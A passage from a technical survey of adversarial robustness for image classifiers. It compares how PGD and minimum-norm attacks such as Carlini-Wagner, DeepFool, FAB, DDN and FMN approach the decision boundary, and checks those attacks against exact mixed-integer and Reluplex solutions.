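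The search can underestimate or overestimate the distance to the boundary, depending on what counts as success. If success means a soft margin of zero, even a perfect search can stop short of the boundary and underestimate the distance. If success means a changed label, the search can overestimate it, because the input with the highest loss isn't always misclassified.

One reason to prefer cross-entropy is that Ding and colleagues found the gradient of the true margin unstable, since it jumps whenever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. Croce and Hein favour losses closer to the margin because an attacker can tell directly from the margin whether an adversarial example exists. Their results, which average accuracy under attack over networks trained for L-infinity robustness, suggest that the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size.

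| Loss | PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Rescaled margin | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The rescaled margin divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by about one or two. But some of these networks (all from 2020 or earlier) had vanishing cross-entropy gradients, a form of gradient masking, so the drop from changing the loss doesn't isolate the effect of the extra classes. Against networks trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

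### A hundred thousand random starts

The equivalence requires PGD to come near the global maximum of the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues examined whether it does by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball around a single image until the loss levelled off. They report results for five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers.

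The endpoints were far apart. The L2 distances between pairs were close to the distance expected between two random points in the ball, and the angles between pairs were close to 90 degrees. Some perturbations even pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image. If the attacks had all been converging on one point, such as the nearest boundary point, the endpoints should have clustered.

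The angles are weaker evidence than they appear that the runs end in different places, because part of each random start may remain in the final perturbation. Suppose two perturbations each consist of an independent random start plus the same shift of 0.2ε in every pixel value, in the direction that raises the loss. The angle between them is still 84 degrees, and they are exactly as far apart as two random points. But the shared shift changes a linear margin by 20% of the most the whole budget could, while the random part changes it by only about 1%. Two perturbations can thus be nearly perpendicular even though most of their effect comes from the same shift.

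A shared component can't be the whole explanation, though. Madry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between two endpoints and found that it fell by a constant factor in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. If the random parts made no difference, the loss would have stayed level, so some of the loss at each endpoint must come from features specific to that endpoint. These measurements compare only the endpoints, so they don't show where the paths crossed the boundary.

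PGD can reach similar losses from many starting points without having found the maximum. Madry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them. Croce and Hein later attacked the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the same paper, using PGD with momentum and seven step sizes. The runs tended to level off at a lower loss than APGD reached, so those runs had not reached the maximum. The networks' accuracy under the two attacks differed little on average, which suggests that the lower loss rarely changed whether an attack succeeded.

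### Counting steps to measure distance

If PGD approaches the boundary at a steady pace, the number of steps it needs to cross should indicate the boundary's distance. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* estimates that distance by multiplying the number of steps by the step size. During adversarial training, the method gives more weight to images that cross in fewer steps. In one version of its weighting formula, with a maximum of ten steps and the adjustable offset set to zero, an image that needs four steps gets a weight of 0.88 and one that needs six gets 0.12.

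When the path starts at the image itself, the estimate is an upper bound on the boundary distance. No pixel value can move more than α per step, so if the label has changed after *k* steps, the boundary is at most *k*α away. In the linear example above, the path crosses on the second step, which gives an estimate of 4/255 for a true distance of 3/255. On a bent path, the estimate can be much too large. A random start adds another source of variation. If the boundary in that example were 3.6/255 away, PGD would cross on the second step from the image but on the third from a typical random point. The published algorithm also counts every point on the path with a correct label, so a path that crossed the boundary and came back would get a higher number than its first crossing implies.

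Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, objected that step counts take only a few values and depend on the path the attack takes. They give an example in which PGD stalled at about the 14th step and never crossed the boundary, so the image received the maximum count of 50 and looked very robust. A version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size followed a very similar path at first, but it kept going and fooled the network at the 15th step. The choice of attack alone had more than tripled the estimated distance to the boundary. This is a single image chosen to make the point, but it shows that a high count can reflect a stalled attack.

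Wang and colleagues also report that networks trained with step-count weights did well against PGD but considerably worse than ordinary adversarial training against the Carlini and Wagner attack, which they attribute to the unreliable distance estimates. They replace the step count with the correct class's probability minus the highest other probability. This gap is continuous, and computing it at the original image requires no attack path. But it doesn't measure distance in the input space either, because two images with the same gap can be at very different distances from the boundary if the network's output changes faster around one than around the other.

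In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) argues that step counts separate robust networks from fragile ones more clearly than losses do. The study recorded 20-step PGD paths for 3,000 correctly classified images on each of three small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. On the normally trained network, failures were most common at the first step. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.2 was 8.4% and 68.2%.

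The comparison puts the losses at a slight disadvantage because the published loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy at that budget, 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect similar losses. These accuracies also limit what the step counts can show, because about 85% of the images that the first network classified correctly, and 89% for the second, were still classified correctly after all 20 steps, even with three random starts. These images all get the maximum count, whether the boundary is just outside the budget or several times farther away.

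At PGD's first step, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 on the network trained with a budget of 0.1, but only 0.20, an angle of almost 80 degrees, on the one trained with 0.2. Durgule attributes this to training with the larger budget, which flattened the loss around each image so that the attack wandered before it settled on a direction. On such a network, the gradient that FGSM uses poorly predicts the direction PGD will take even one step later.

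## How Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and later minimum-norm attacks move

To find the nearest boundary point, an attack has to reach the decision boundary and then move along it to the point closest to the image. PGD crosses the boundary and keeps going. Minimum-norm attacks are designed to end at the boundary. DeepFool doesn't move along it, and the others do so in different ways.

### The normal condition

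The normal at a boundary point is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which is also the direction of the margin's gradient there. If *x* + *r* is the nearest boundary point in L2, and we ignore the limits on pixel values, the perturbation *r* has to be parallel to the normal at that point:

*r* = −λ∇*m*(*x* + *r*), for some λ > 0

If *r* weren't parallel to the normal, part of it would run along the boundary, and moving the boundary point slightly in the opposite direction would bring it closer to the image. The same result follows from inflating a sphere around the image until it first touches the boundary. The sphere and the boundary share a tangent plane at that point, and the sphere's radius there is perpendicular to the plane.

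The earlier example with the margin 1 − 2*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ fits the condition. For an image at the origin, the nearest boundary point is (0.475, −0.107), where the gradient is (−2.107, 0.475), or −4.44 times the perturbation. The initial gradient line crosses the boundary at (0.5, 0), where the perturbation is 14 degrees from the normal.

Boundary points other than the nearest can also meet the condition. Suppose the margin is 1 − *x*₁²/4 − *x*₂², so the boundary is an ellipse, and the image is at (0.5, 0). Four boundary points meet the condition. Two of them, at (0.67, ±0.94), are the nearest, at a distance of 0.96. The other two are the ends of the long axis, at distances of 1.5 and 2.5.

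The boundary's curvature distinguishes these cases. If a point meets the condition at distance *d*, all neighbouring boundary points are farther from the image when the curvature is greater than −1/*d* in every direction along the boundary. A boundary that is flat or bows towards the image always passes this test, but one that curves round the image has negative curvature and passes only if it curves less tightly than a sphere of radius *d*. At (2, 0) the ellipse has a curvature of −2, well below the limit of −0.67, so moving along the boundary in either direction brings the point closer to the image. Passing the test guarantees only a local minimum, because a different stretch of the boundary may be closer.

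The boundary of a ReLU network also has creases. If a crease points towards the image, the nearest point can lie on the crease, where the boundary has no single normal. In L-infinity, the equivalent condition is that every pixel value with a nonzero gradient at the boundary point changes by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the margin.

### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner replaces the requirement that the label change with a penalty. In its untargeted form, it minimises

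‖*r*‖² + *c* · max(*m*(*x* + *r*), −κ)

The confidence parameter κ is normally zero, so the penalty disappears once the margin is negative. The constant *c* weights the penalty against the distance. Carlini and Wagner run a targeted version, which replaces the margin with the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for targeting every class and keeping the closest result.

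While the label is still correct, the two terms balance where 2*r* = −*c*∇*m*, so *r* is normal to the surface of constant margin at that point. In the example with the nearest point at (0.475, −0.107), *c* = 0.4 puts the balance point at (0.417, −0.083), where the margin is still 0.13 and the attack fails. At *c* = 0.45 the balance point reaches the boundary. For any larger *c*, the exact minimum stays at the nearest boundary point, because moving past it increases the distance without reducing the penalty.

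In general, the smallest constant that works is 2*d*/*G*, where *d* is the boundary distance and *G* is the length of the margin's gradient at the nearest boundary point. Both vary from image to image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best constants for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger constants, as the formula predicts if their boundaries are farther away and their gradients are shorter.

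A constant that is too large can stop gradient descent from finding the exact minimum, even though it doesn't move that minimum. Carlini and Wagner explain that the first steps then reduce the penalty greedily and ignore distance. On MNIST, constants below 0.1 rarely worked, while constants above 1 always worked but gave longer perturbations. The smallest constant that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best constant's result in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

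The penalty makes the path zigzag across the boundary. The table shows the steps of plain gradient descent on the same example, with *c* = 1 and a step size of 0.05. Its angles are relative to the initial gradient line.

| Step | Distance from image | Margin | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.476 | 0.028 | 6.9° |
| 7 | 0.533 | −0.096 | 8.1° |
| 8 | 0.480 | 0.017 | 8.1° |
| 9 | 0.538 | −0.107 | 9.1° |
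| 10 | 0.484 | 0.007 | 9.1° |
| 11 | 0.542 | −0.118 | 9.8° |
| 12 | 0.488 | −0.001 | 9.8° |
| Nearest boundary point | 0.487 | 0 | 12.7° |

On the misclassified side of the boundary, only the distance term is active, so the point moves straight back towards the original image and the perturbation's direction doesn't change. On the correctly classified side, the penalty pushes the point out again in a slightly different direction. With small steps, these movements nearly cancel along the normal, leaving a slow drift along the boundary. The drift stops when the perturbation has no component along the boundary, which is the normal condition.

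The real path is less regular because the attack uses Adam, an optimiser with momentum and a separate step size for each variable. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of *c* for each image, with 10,000 steps each. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library, gives pseudocode for the outer loop, which solves the problem for one value of *c*, keeps the result if it fools the network and is closer to the original image than any earlier success, and then updates *c*.

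The penalty uses logits because a fixed constant doesn't work with probabilities. Where the network assigns its label a probability near 1, small changes to the image barely change the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary. On MNIST with random target classes, the logit penalty gave an average L2 perturbation of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy. Three penalties built directly on probabilities succeeded in 44% to 55% of cases.

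With a positive κ, the attack looks for the nearest point where the margin is −κ, and the direction to that point can differ from the direction to the boundary. In the example, setting κ = 1 changes the best direction from 12.7 to 20.4 degrees. The straight line from the attack's point back to the image crosses the boundary only 1% farther from the image than the nearest boundary point, but in a clearly different place.

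To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (tanh(*w*) + 1)/2 and searches over *w*. This changes the attack's path, because a small change in *w* moves a pixel value *p* by 2*p*(1 − *p*) times that change. The same change in *w* therefore moves a mid-grey value of 0.5 about 25 times as far as a nearly black one of 0.01. Projecting pixel values back into range after each step gave almost the same average perturbation size (3.41, compared with 3.47 for the tanh form), so the choice seems to have little effect on where the attack ends.

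### DeepFool stops at the first crossing

DeepFool needs no constant. At each step it picks the rival whose linearised boundary is closest and moves the point straight onto that boundary:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *m*(*x*ₜ)∇*m*(*x*ₜ) / ‖∇*m*(*x*ₜ)‖²

Here *m* is the gap to the chosen rival class. The loop ends the first time the label changes. The steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

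Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. (2016) point out that with two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for solving *m* = 0, where *m* is the margin. Because an image has thousands of pixel values, the solutions form a surface. The step length is zero wherever the margin is zero, so the method can stop at any point on that surface. The original image is used only as the starting point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, identify this as the attack's main problem, since nothing in it steers the search towards a solution close to the image.

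In the first example, DeepFool reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0) in one step, and more steps can't improve the result. Its perturbation is only 3% longer than the shortest one. DeepFool does much worse on the ellipse. The gradient at the image, (0.5, 0), is small, so the linear estimate moves the point a distance of 3.75 to (4.25, 0), well past the boundary at (2, 0). The direction is also wrong, because (2, 0) is 1.5 from the image, 57% farther than the nearest boundary point.

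Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found both errors in real networks. A minimal perturbation should stop fooling the network as soon as it is shortened, but on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, DeepFool's success rate dropped sharply only when they scaled its perturbations to about 0.9 of their original length. They also measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, which should be 1 for a minimal perturbation.

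| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (large) | 0.21 | 0.80 |

DeepFool's endpoints lie past the boundary, so some of the misalignment in the table may arise after the crossing. Distances measured at the boundary are better evidence because they exclude this overshoot. On a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, a line search back to the boundary shortened DeepFool's perturbations from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool's perturbations measured 0.09 after the same search, so DeepFool's crossing points were nearly 80% farther from the input. On three adversarially trained networks, the gap was 9%, 19% and 54%. The theory predicts smaller gaps if adversarial training flattens the boundary.

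### Two ways to bring the image back in

SuperDeepFool adds one operation to DeepFool. After DeepFool reaches a point *x̃* past or on the boundary, the attack computes the normal *w* there and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it:

*x* = *x*₀ + [(*x̃* − *x*₀)·*w* / ‖*w*‖²] *w*

where *x*₀ is the original image. In the first example, DeepFool's (0.5, 0) becomes (0.471, −0.118), which has a direction of 14.0 degrees instead of the ideal 12.7. The margin there is still slightly positive, so DeepFool runs again from that point and reaches the boundary at a distance within 0.1% of the minimum.

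Projection can't work alone, because each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the normal. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that repeated projections either align the perturbation with the gradient or shrink it to zero. DeepFool's steps restore the length. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.15. Alternating one DeepFool step with one projection gave 0.13, and one step with three projections gave 0.14. The best version, at 0.10, ran DeepFool until the label changed before each projection. The researchers speculate that extra projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

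SuperDeepFool doesn't fully enforce the normal condition, because its loop ends as soon as a projected point has a wrong label, whatever the angle. If the boundary curves towards the image, the projected point usually falls short of it and the corrections continue. If the boundary curves around the image, as the ellipse does, the tangent plane lies beyond it, so the first projected point already has a wrong label and the loop ends after one correction. This may partly explain why the average cosines in the table stay well below 1.

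FAB, Croce and Hein's attack, uses the original image at every step. It linearises the boundary at the current point and projects both the current point and the original image onto the resulting plane. The two projections coincide when the perturbation is parallel to the plane's normal. Otherwise, FAB moves to a weighted average of them, which lies on the same plane but closer to the original image than DeepFool's next point.

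FAB weights the image's projection by the current point's distance to the plane divided by the sum of the current point's and the image's distances to it, up to a cap such as 0.1. This weight is small near the boundary because the linearisation is only reliable close to the current point. Exactly on the boundary the weight is zero, and FAB would stall there as DeepFool does. To prevent this, FAB moves the point 10% of the way back to the image whenever the label changes, then continues.

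In the first example, one such retreat puts the point at about (0.47, 0). The image's projection from there is (0.474, −0.112), very near the true answer, but FAB gives it only about 5% of the weight. The path therefore turns by roughly one degree, and FAB needs many iterations. FAB also steps slightly past the plane to cross the boundary faster, and finishes with a three-step search along the line between its best result and the image.

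On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Croce and Hein found that adding the weighted average improved on DeepFool even without the retreat. With the retreat but no weight on the image's projection, the attack did worse than the full version with the same number of restarts. The pull towards the image thus improves the attack beyond what repeated crossings alone achieve.

### Growing and shrinking the budget

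DDN and FMN turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by changing the budget after every step, instead of running a full attack for each budget.

Rony and colleagues' DDN attack takes a step of fixed length along the cross-entropy gradient, then rescales the whole perturbation to length ε. If the point before the step was adversarial, ε is multiplied by 1 − γ, and otherwise by 1 + γ. The sphere of radius ε around the image therefore expands until it crosses the decision boundary, and its radius then oscillates. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies ε by 1 − γ², or 0.9975 for γ = 0.05, so the oscillation also refines the perturbation's length.

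DDN resets the perturbation's length separately, so the gradient step affects only its direction. The part of the gradient tangent to the sphere turns the perturbation towards higher loss. Rony and colleagues note that when the boundary is tangent to the sphere, the gradient points the same way as the perturbation, which then stops turning. This is the normal condition again, but it holds exactly only with two classes. Suppose the correct class and its main rival each have a probability of 0.45 at the boundary, and a third class has 0.10. If the gradient of the third class's logit gap is as long as the rival's and at right angles to it, the cross-entropy gradient is 12.5 degrees away from the normal, and DDN would settle in a slightly wrong direction.

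FMN avoids this by following the gradient of the margin. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) also designed it to work in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the budget to the current perturbation's size plus *m*/*D*, the linear estimate of the remaining distance in the chosen norm. In the first worked example, the initial budget is 0.5, which is within 3% of the answer. After the first success, FMN raises and lowers the budget by small percentages, as DDN does, but shrinks those percentages towards zero to damp the oscillation.

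Unlike DDN, FMN lets the perturbation be smaller than the budget. Pintor and colleagues argue that forcing the perturbation to use the full budget hinders the search in norms other than L2, particularly sparse ones. They describe the point FMN finds as a local optimum on the boundary, where the gradients of the loss and of the norm constraint point in opposite directions. In L2, this means the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary.

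FMN needs larger steps for the L-infinity norm than for the others. It sets the L2 length of each step, and a step of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each by only about 0.018. An L-infinity perturbation has to move almost every pixel value to the edge of the budget, including those with small gradients, so Pintor and colleagues tried initial steps of 10 to 1,000 for that norm and 1 to 10 for the others.

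### Following the boundary inwards

The Brendel-Bethge attack (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*) starts on the other side of the decision boundary, at the closest image in the dataset that the network labels differently. A binary search of up to ten steps along the line to the original image finds a boundary point, which may be very far from the nearest boundary point. The attack then follows the boundary towards the original image.

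At each step, the attack linearises the boundary at the current point and finds the point on the resulting plane closest to the original image, within the pixel limits and a trust region. The trust region is a small ball around the current point where the linearisation should hold. Measuring the distance to the original image in a different norm gives an attack for that norm. In L2, ignoring the pixel limits, the steps stop moving along the boundary when no point on the tangent plane is closer to the original image than the current point, which means the perturbation is parallel to the plane's normal.

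FAB and Brendel-Bethge thus solve closely related geometric problems, but Brendel-Bethge always takes the step that most reduces the distance, while FAB mixes in only a little of the original image's projection. Staying near the boundary may also help an attack succeed on a network whose gradient is uninformative at the original image, because Brendel and colleagues consider the boundary the region most likely to have reliable gradients. DeepFool and FMN normally start at the image, so they depend on the gradient there from the first step.

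### Perturbations that change few pixel values

The L0 count has no useful gradient, because it stays the same when a change grows or shrinks slightly. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation, in which a change of size δ contributes δ²/(δ² + σ). With the paper's setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack divides this approximate count by the number of pixel values, adds the margin clipped at zero, and minimises the sum.

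As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the loss term disappears when the label changes, so the attack alternates between crossing the boundary and reducing the perturbation. The approximation's gradient is nearly 300 times as large for a change of 0.018 as for one of 0.3, so small changes shrink quickly while large ones hardly shrink. An L2 penalty, by contrast, shrinks every change in proportion to its size.

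Gradient descent still leaves many tiny nonzero changes. After each step, σ-zero removes every change below a threshold, initially 0.3. It raises the threshold while the image is adversarial and lowers it otherwise, much as FMN adjusts its budget. Cinà and colleagues also rescale the gradient at every step so that its largest entry is 1, and they don't need to search over a trade-off constant.

A perturbation that changes few pixel values is generally far from parallel to the boundary's normal in L2, so its alignment with the normal doesn't measure its quality. An L0 attack may instead reach a local minimum where it cannot drop any pixel from its chosen set, even though a smaller set of other pixels would work. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack repeatedly runs their L2 attack and freezes the pixels that matter least, and they describe the final set as minimal but possibly not minimum.

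### The attacks side by side

The table describes each attack in its usual form. "At rest" means the condition holds if the attack settles at a smooth boundary point in L2, away from the pixel limits.

| Attack | Starting side | Loss | What shortens the perturbation | Stopping point | Normal condition | Remaining risk of a local minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Correct | Clipped logit difference | Distance term | Step limit for each *c*; closest success | At rest, if κ = 0 | Lower with restarts and all target classes |
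| DeepFool | Correct | Gap to the closest rival | Nothing | First changed label | No | High, and its result may not even be a local minimum |
| SuperDeepFool | Correct | Gap to the closest rival | Projection onto the normal | First projected point with a wrong label | Partly | Single path, may stop early |
| FAB | Correct | Gap to the closest rival | Image's projection and 10% retreat | Step limit, then line search | At rest | Lower with random restarts |
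| DDN | Correct | Cross-entropy | Shrinking sphere | Step limit; closest success | Approximately | Single start |
| FMN | Correct or wrong | Margin | Shrinking budget | Step limit; closest success | At rest | Lower with a second start on the wrong side |
| Brendel-Bethge | Wrong | Margin | Each step minimises distance | Step limit | At rest | Depends on the starting image |
| σ-zero | Correct | Clipped margin | Smooth count and threshold | Step limit; fewest changes | Not applicable | Wrong set of pixels |

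### What remains after the condition holds

On the ellipse, the point (2, 0) meets the normal condition but isn't a local minimum. An attack that slides along the boundary would leave this point after any small sideways displacement, since moving either way along the boundary leads closer to the image. Carlini-Wagner, DDN and FMN can all leave it this way, but DeepFool has already stopped.

A true local minimum, like the one in the earlier three-class example, is harder to escape. Small steps along the boundary can't help there, so the attack has to start somewhere else or aim at another class. Carlini and Wagner draw new starting points from a ball around the image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. FAB draws them from a sphere with half that radius. Both methods sample closer to the image as they find closer adversarial examples, but neither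 guarantees a starting point that leads to the nearest boundary point.

Targeting each class in turn covers classes that the untargeted path would miss. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which combines minimum-norm attacks into ensembles, uses the target only to guide the path, so a run aimed at one class still counts if it ends in another.

An ensemble helps most when its members fail on different images. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations of one technique and therefore tend to fail on the same images. FMN runs from the same image with different step sizes may all end on the same stretch of boundary, while a Brendel-Bethge run that starts from a distant image can approach the original along a different stretch. Agreement between two attacks that start on opposite sides of the boundary is therefore better evidence of a global minimum than agreement between two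 that start at the original image, though both attacks could still have missed a closer point.

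## Exact computation: attacks checked against the true nearest boundary

On a small network, an exact solver can rule out a closer boundary point, which agreement between attacks can't do. Compared with exact solutions, most single attacks overestimate the distance to the boundary by roughly 5 to 20%, and the shortest distance found by a pool of attacks is 2 to 5% too long on average. It is much less clear whether the attacks reach the nearest point itself.

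### Writing a network as a mixed-integer program

A ReLU is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. If we knew which ReLUs were on at the nearest boundary point, the network would be linear there, and finding that point under L-infinity distance would be a linear program, which computers solve routinely. The problem is hard because the solver also has to find the right combination of on and off.

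Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give a ReLU a switch *a*, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input *s* must lie between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output *z* obeys four constraints:

*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *s*, *z* ≤ *ua*, *z* ≤ *s* − *l*(1 − *a*)

When *a* = 0, the first and third constraints force *z* to be 0. When *a* = 1, the second and fourth force *z* to equal *s*. Other linear constraints connect the layers and require another class to outscore the correct one. For L-infinity, the program minimises a number *t* while keeping every pixel change between −*t* and *t*. The L1 norm also keeps the program linear, while L2 makes the objective quadratic. The program is called mixed-integer because the switches must be whole numbers while the pixel values vary continuously.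 The program's minimum is the distance to the nearest boundary.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, both 0, and its margin is 2 − *x*₁ − 4·ReLU(*x*₂ − 0.5), ignoring the limits on pixel values. With the ReLU off, the margin is 2 − *x*₁, and the boundary is 2 away in L-infinity distance. With it on, the margin is 4 − *x*₁ − 4*x*₂, which reaches zero at (0.8, 0.8), only 0.8 away. The solver considers both cases and returns 0.8. The gradient at the image is (−1, 0), so FGSM and DeepFool change only *x*₁ and cross the boundary at (2, 0), which is 2.5 times as far away as the nearest boundary point.

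With *k* switches there are 2^*k* combinations, but a solver rarely has to try them all. It first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives an easy problem whose answer is a lower bound on the true distance. It then fixes switches one at a time and drops any branch that cannot contain a closer adversarial example than the closest found so far. When the lower bound reaches the distance of that example, the solver has proved that no closer one exists.

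### Why only small networks are feasible

Solving time depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many could be either on or off within the search region. Tjeng and colleagues bound each ReLU's input before the main search, and a ReLU that can only be on, or only off, needs no switch. They then check whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed L-infinity budget, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

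| Network | Budget | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs (average) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained for provable robustness | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained for provable robustness | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

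The 500-unit network took about 20 times as long per image as the one with 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on 16% of the smaller network's images. The large network is unusual, though, because its training minimised a provable bound on the worst-case loss, and it misclassified 73% of the test images before any attack. An ordinary network of that size would probably have far more undecided ReLUs. Finding the distance to the boundary can also be harder than checking a small perturbation budget, because the search region must reach the boundary, and a larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided.

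### What NP-completeness says about trained networks

A better solver is unlikely to remove this difficulty for every network. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given L-infinity distance of an input is NP-complete. The proof assumes that images use a fixed number of bits, as digital images do. The result extends to other norms and to targeted attacks.

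The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed adversarial example quickly by running the network on it. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, Marro and Lombardi start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. They take an image whose pixel values are all 0.5 and let each value change by up to 0.5, so it can end up anywhere between 0 and 1. Values above 0.5 stand for true and the rest for false. They build a ReLU network that changes its label exactly when the altered image satisfies the formula. An adversarial example therefore exists if and only if the formula has a solution, so a fast attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would also solve 3SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

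Approximating the distance to the nearest boundary is also hard in the worst case. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of that distance unless P = NP.

Both are worst-case results. The proof uses a network constructed to encode a logical formula rather than one trained on photographs. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose such networks without considering how likely they are to arise, and that an average-case result would need assumptions about the training data. The theorem is compatible with PGD finding the nearest boundary for every image on every network now in use, and also with PGD missing it most of the time, so measurements are needed to find out how often PGD succeeds.

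### Carlini-Wagner against exact solutions

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made the first such measurements in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used Reluplex, a solver that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists, and ran a binary search until they knew the distance to the nearest one to within 0.001. Their MNIST network had only 24 hidden units per layer and about 20,000 weights. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten images, giving 90 problems for each network and norm. The table covers the problems that Reluplex finished.

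| Network | Norm | Problems solved | Carlini-Wagner distance | Exact distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Normally trained | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregard the third row because the solver finished too few problems. The first row has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The attack's distances averaged 0.042 on the solved problems but 0.063 on all 90, so Reluplex mostly solved problems where the boundary was close. In the last row, the average improvement is 6.3%, but the two average distances differ by only about 1%, so the largest relative errors must have come from problems with short distances.

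In many cases the attack did much worse than its average, and the exact solution was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's result. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact solutions were 21% to 47% closer across the target classes. When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too.

Carlini and colleagues looked at the worst cases and found that gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example, then settled in a worse local minimum. When they first took a small step from the image towards the exact solution, gradient descent reached it. Random steps didn't help much.

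They nevertheless took the results to support Madry and colleagues' view that first-order attacks are close to universal. That seems reasonable for measuring robustness, since an average error of 12% would seldom change whether a defence is judged effective. Adversarial training raised the average exact distance about fourfold on the 35 L-infinity problems that Reluplex solved for both networks, far more than the attack's error. But the same experiment is evidence against a common crossing point, because the attack's worst errors came from reaching a different part of the boundary.

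### PGD near the edge of its budget

Tjeng and colleagues instead counted the images on which the solver found an adversarial example within the budget and PGD didn't. The solver gave a definite answer for every MNIST test image on four networks with the same convolutional architecture, each trained for provable robustness to a different L-infinity budget. The last column below leaves out images that the network misclassified before any attack.

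| Budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

At the largest budget, PGD failed to find an adversarial example for more than two in five of the images that had one within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD rarely failed when the boundary was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as the boundary distance approached the budget. They explain that PGD succeeds only if its random start lies in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. When the boundary is just within the budget, that region is likely to be small.

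The two-pixel network above behaves this way. PGD can fool it at budgets below 2 only if the random start puts *x*₂ above 0.5, where the ReLU is on. This happens for 19% of random starts at a budget of 0.8, the exact boundary distance, and for 34% at 1.6, twice that distance.

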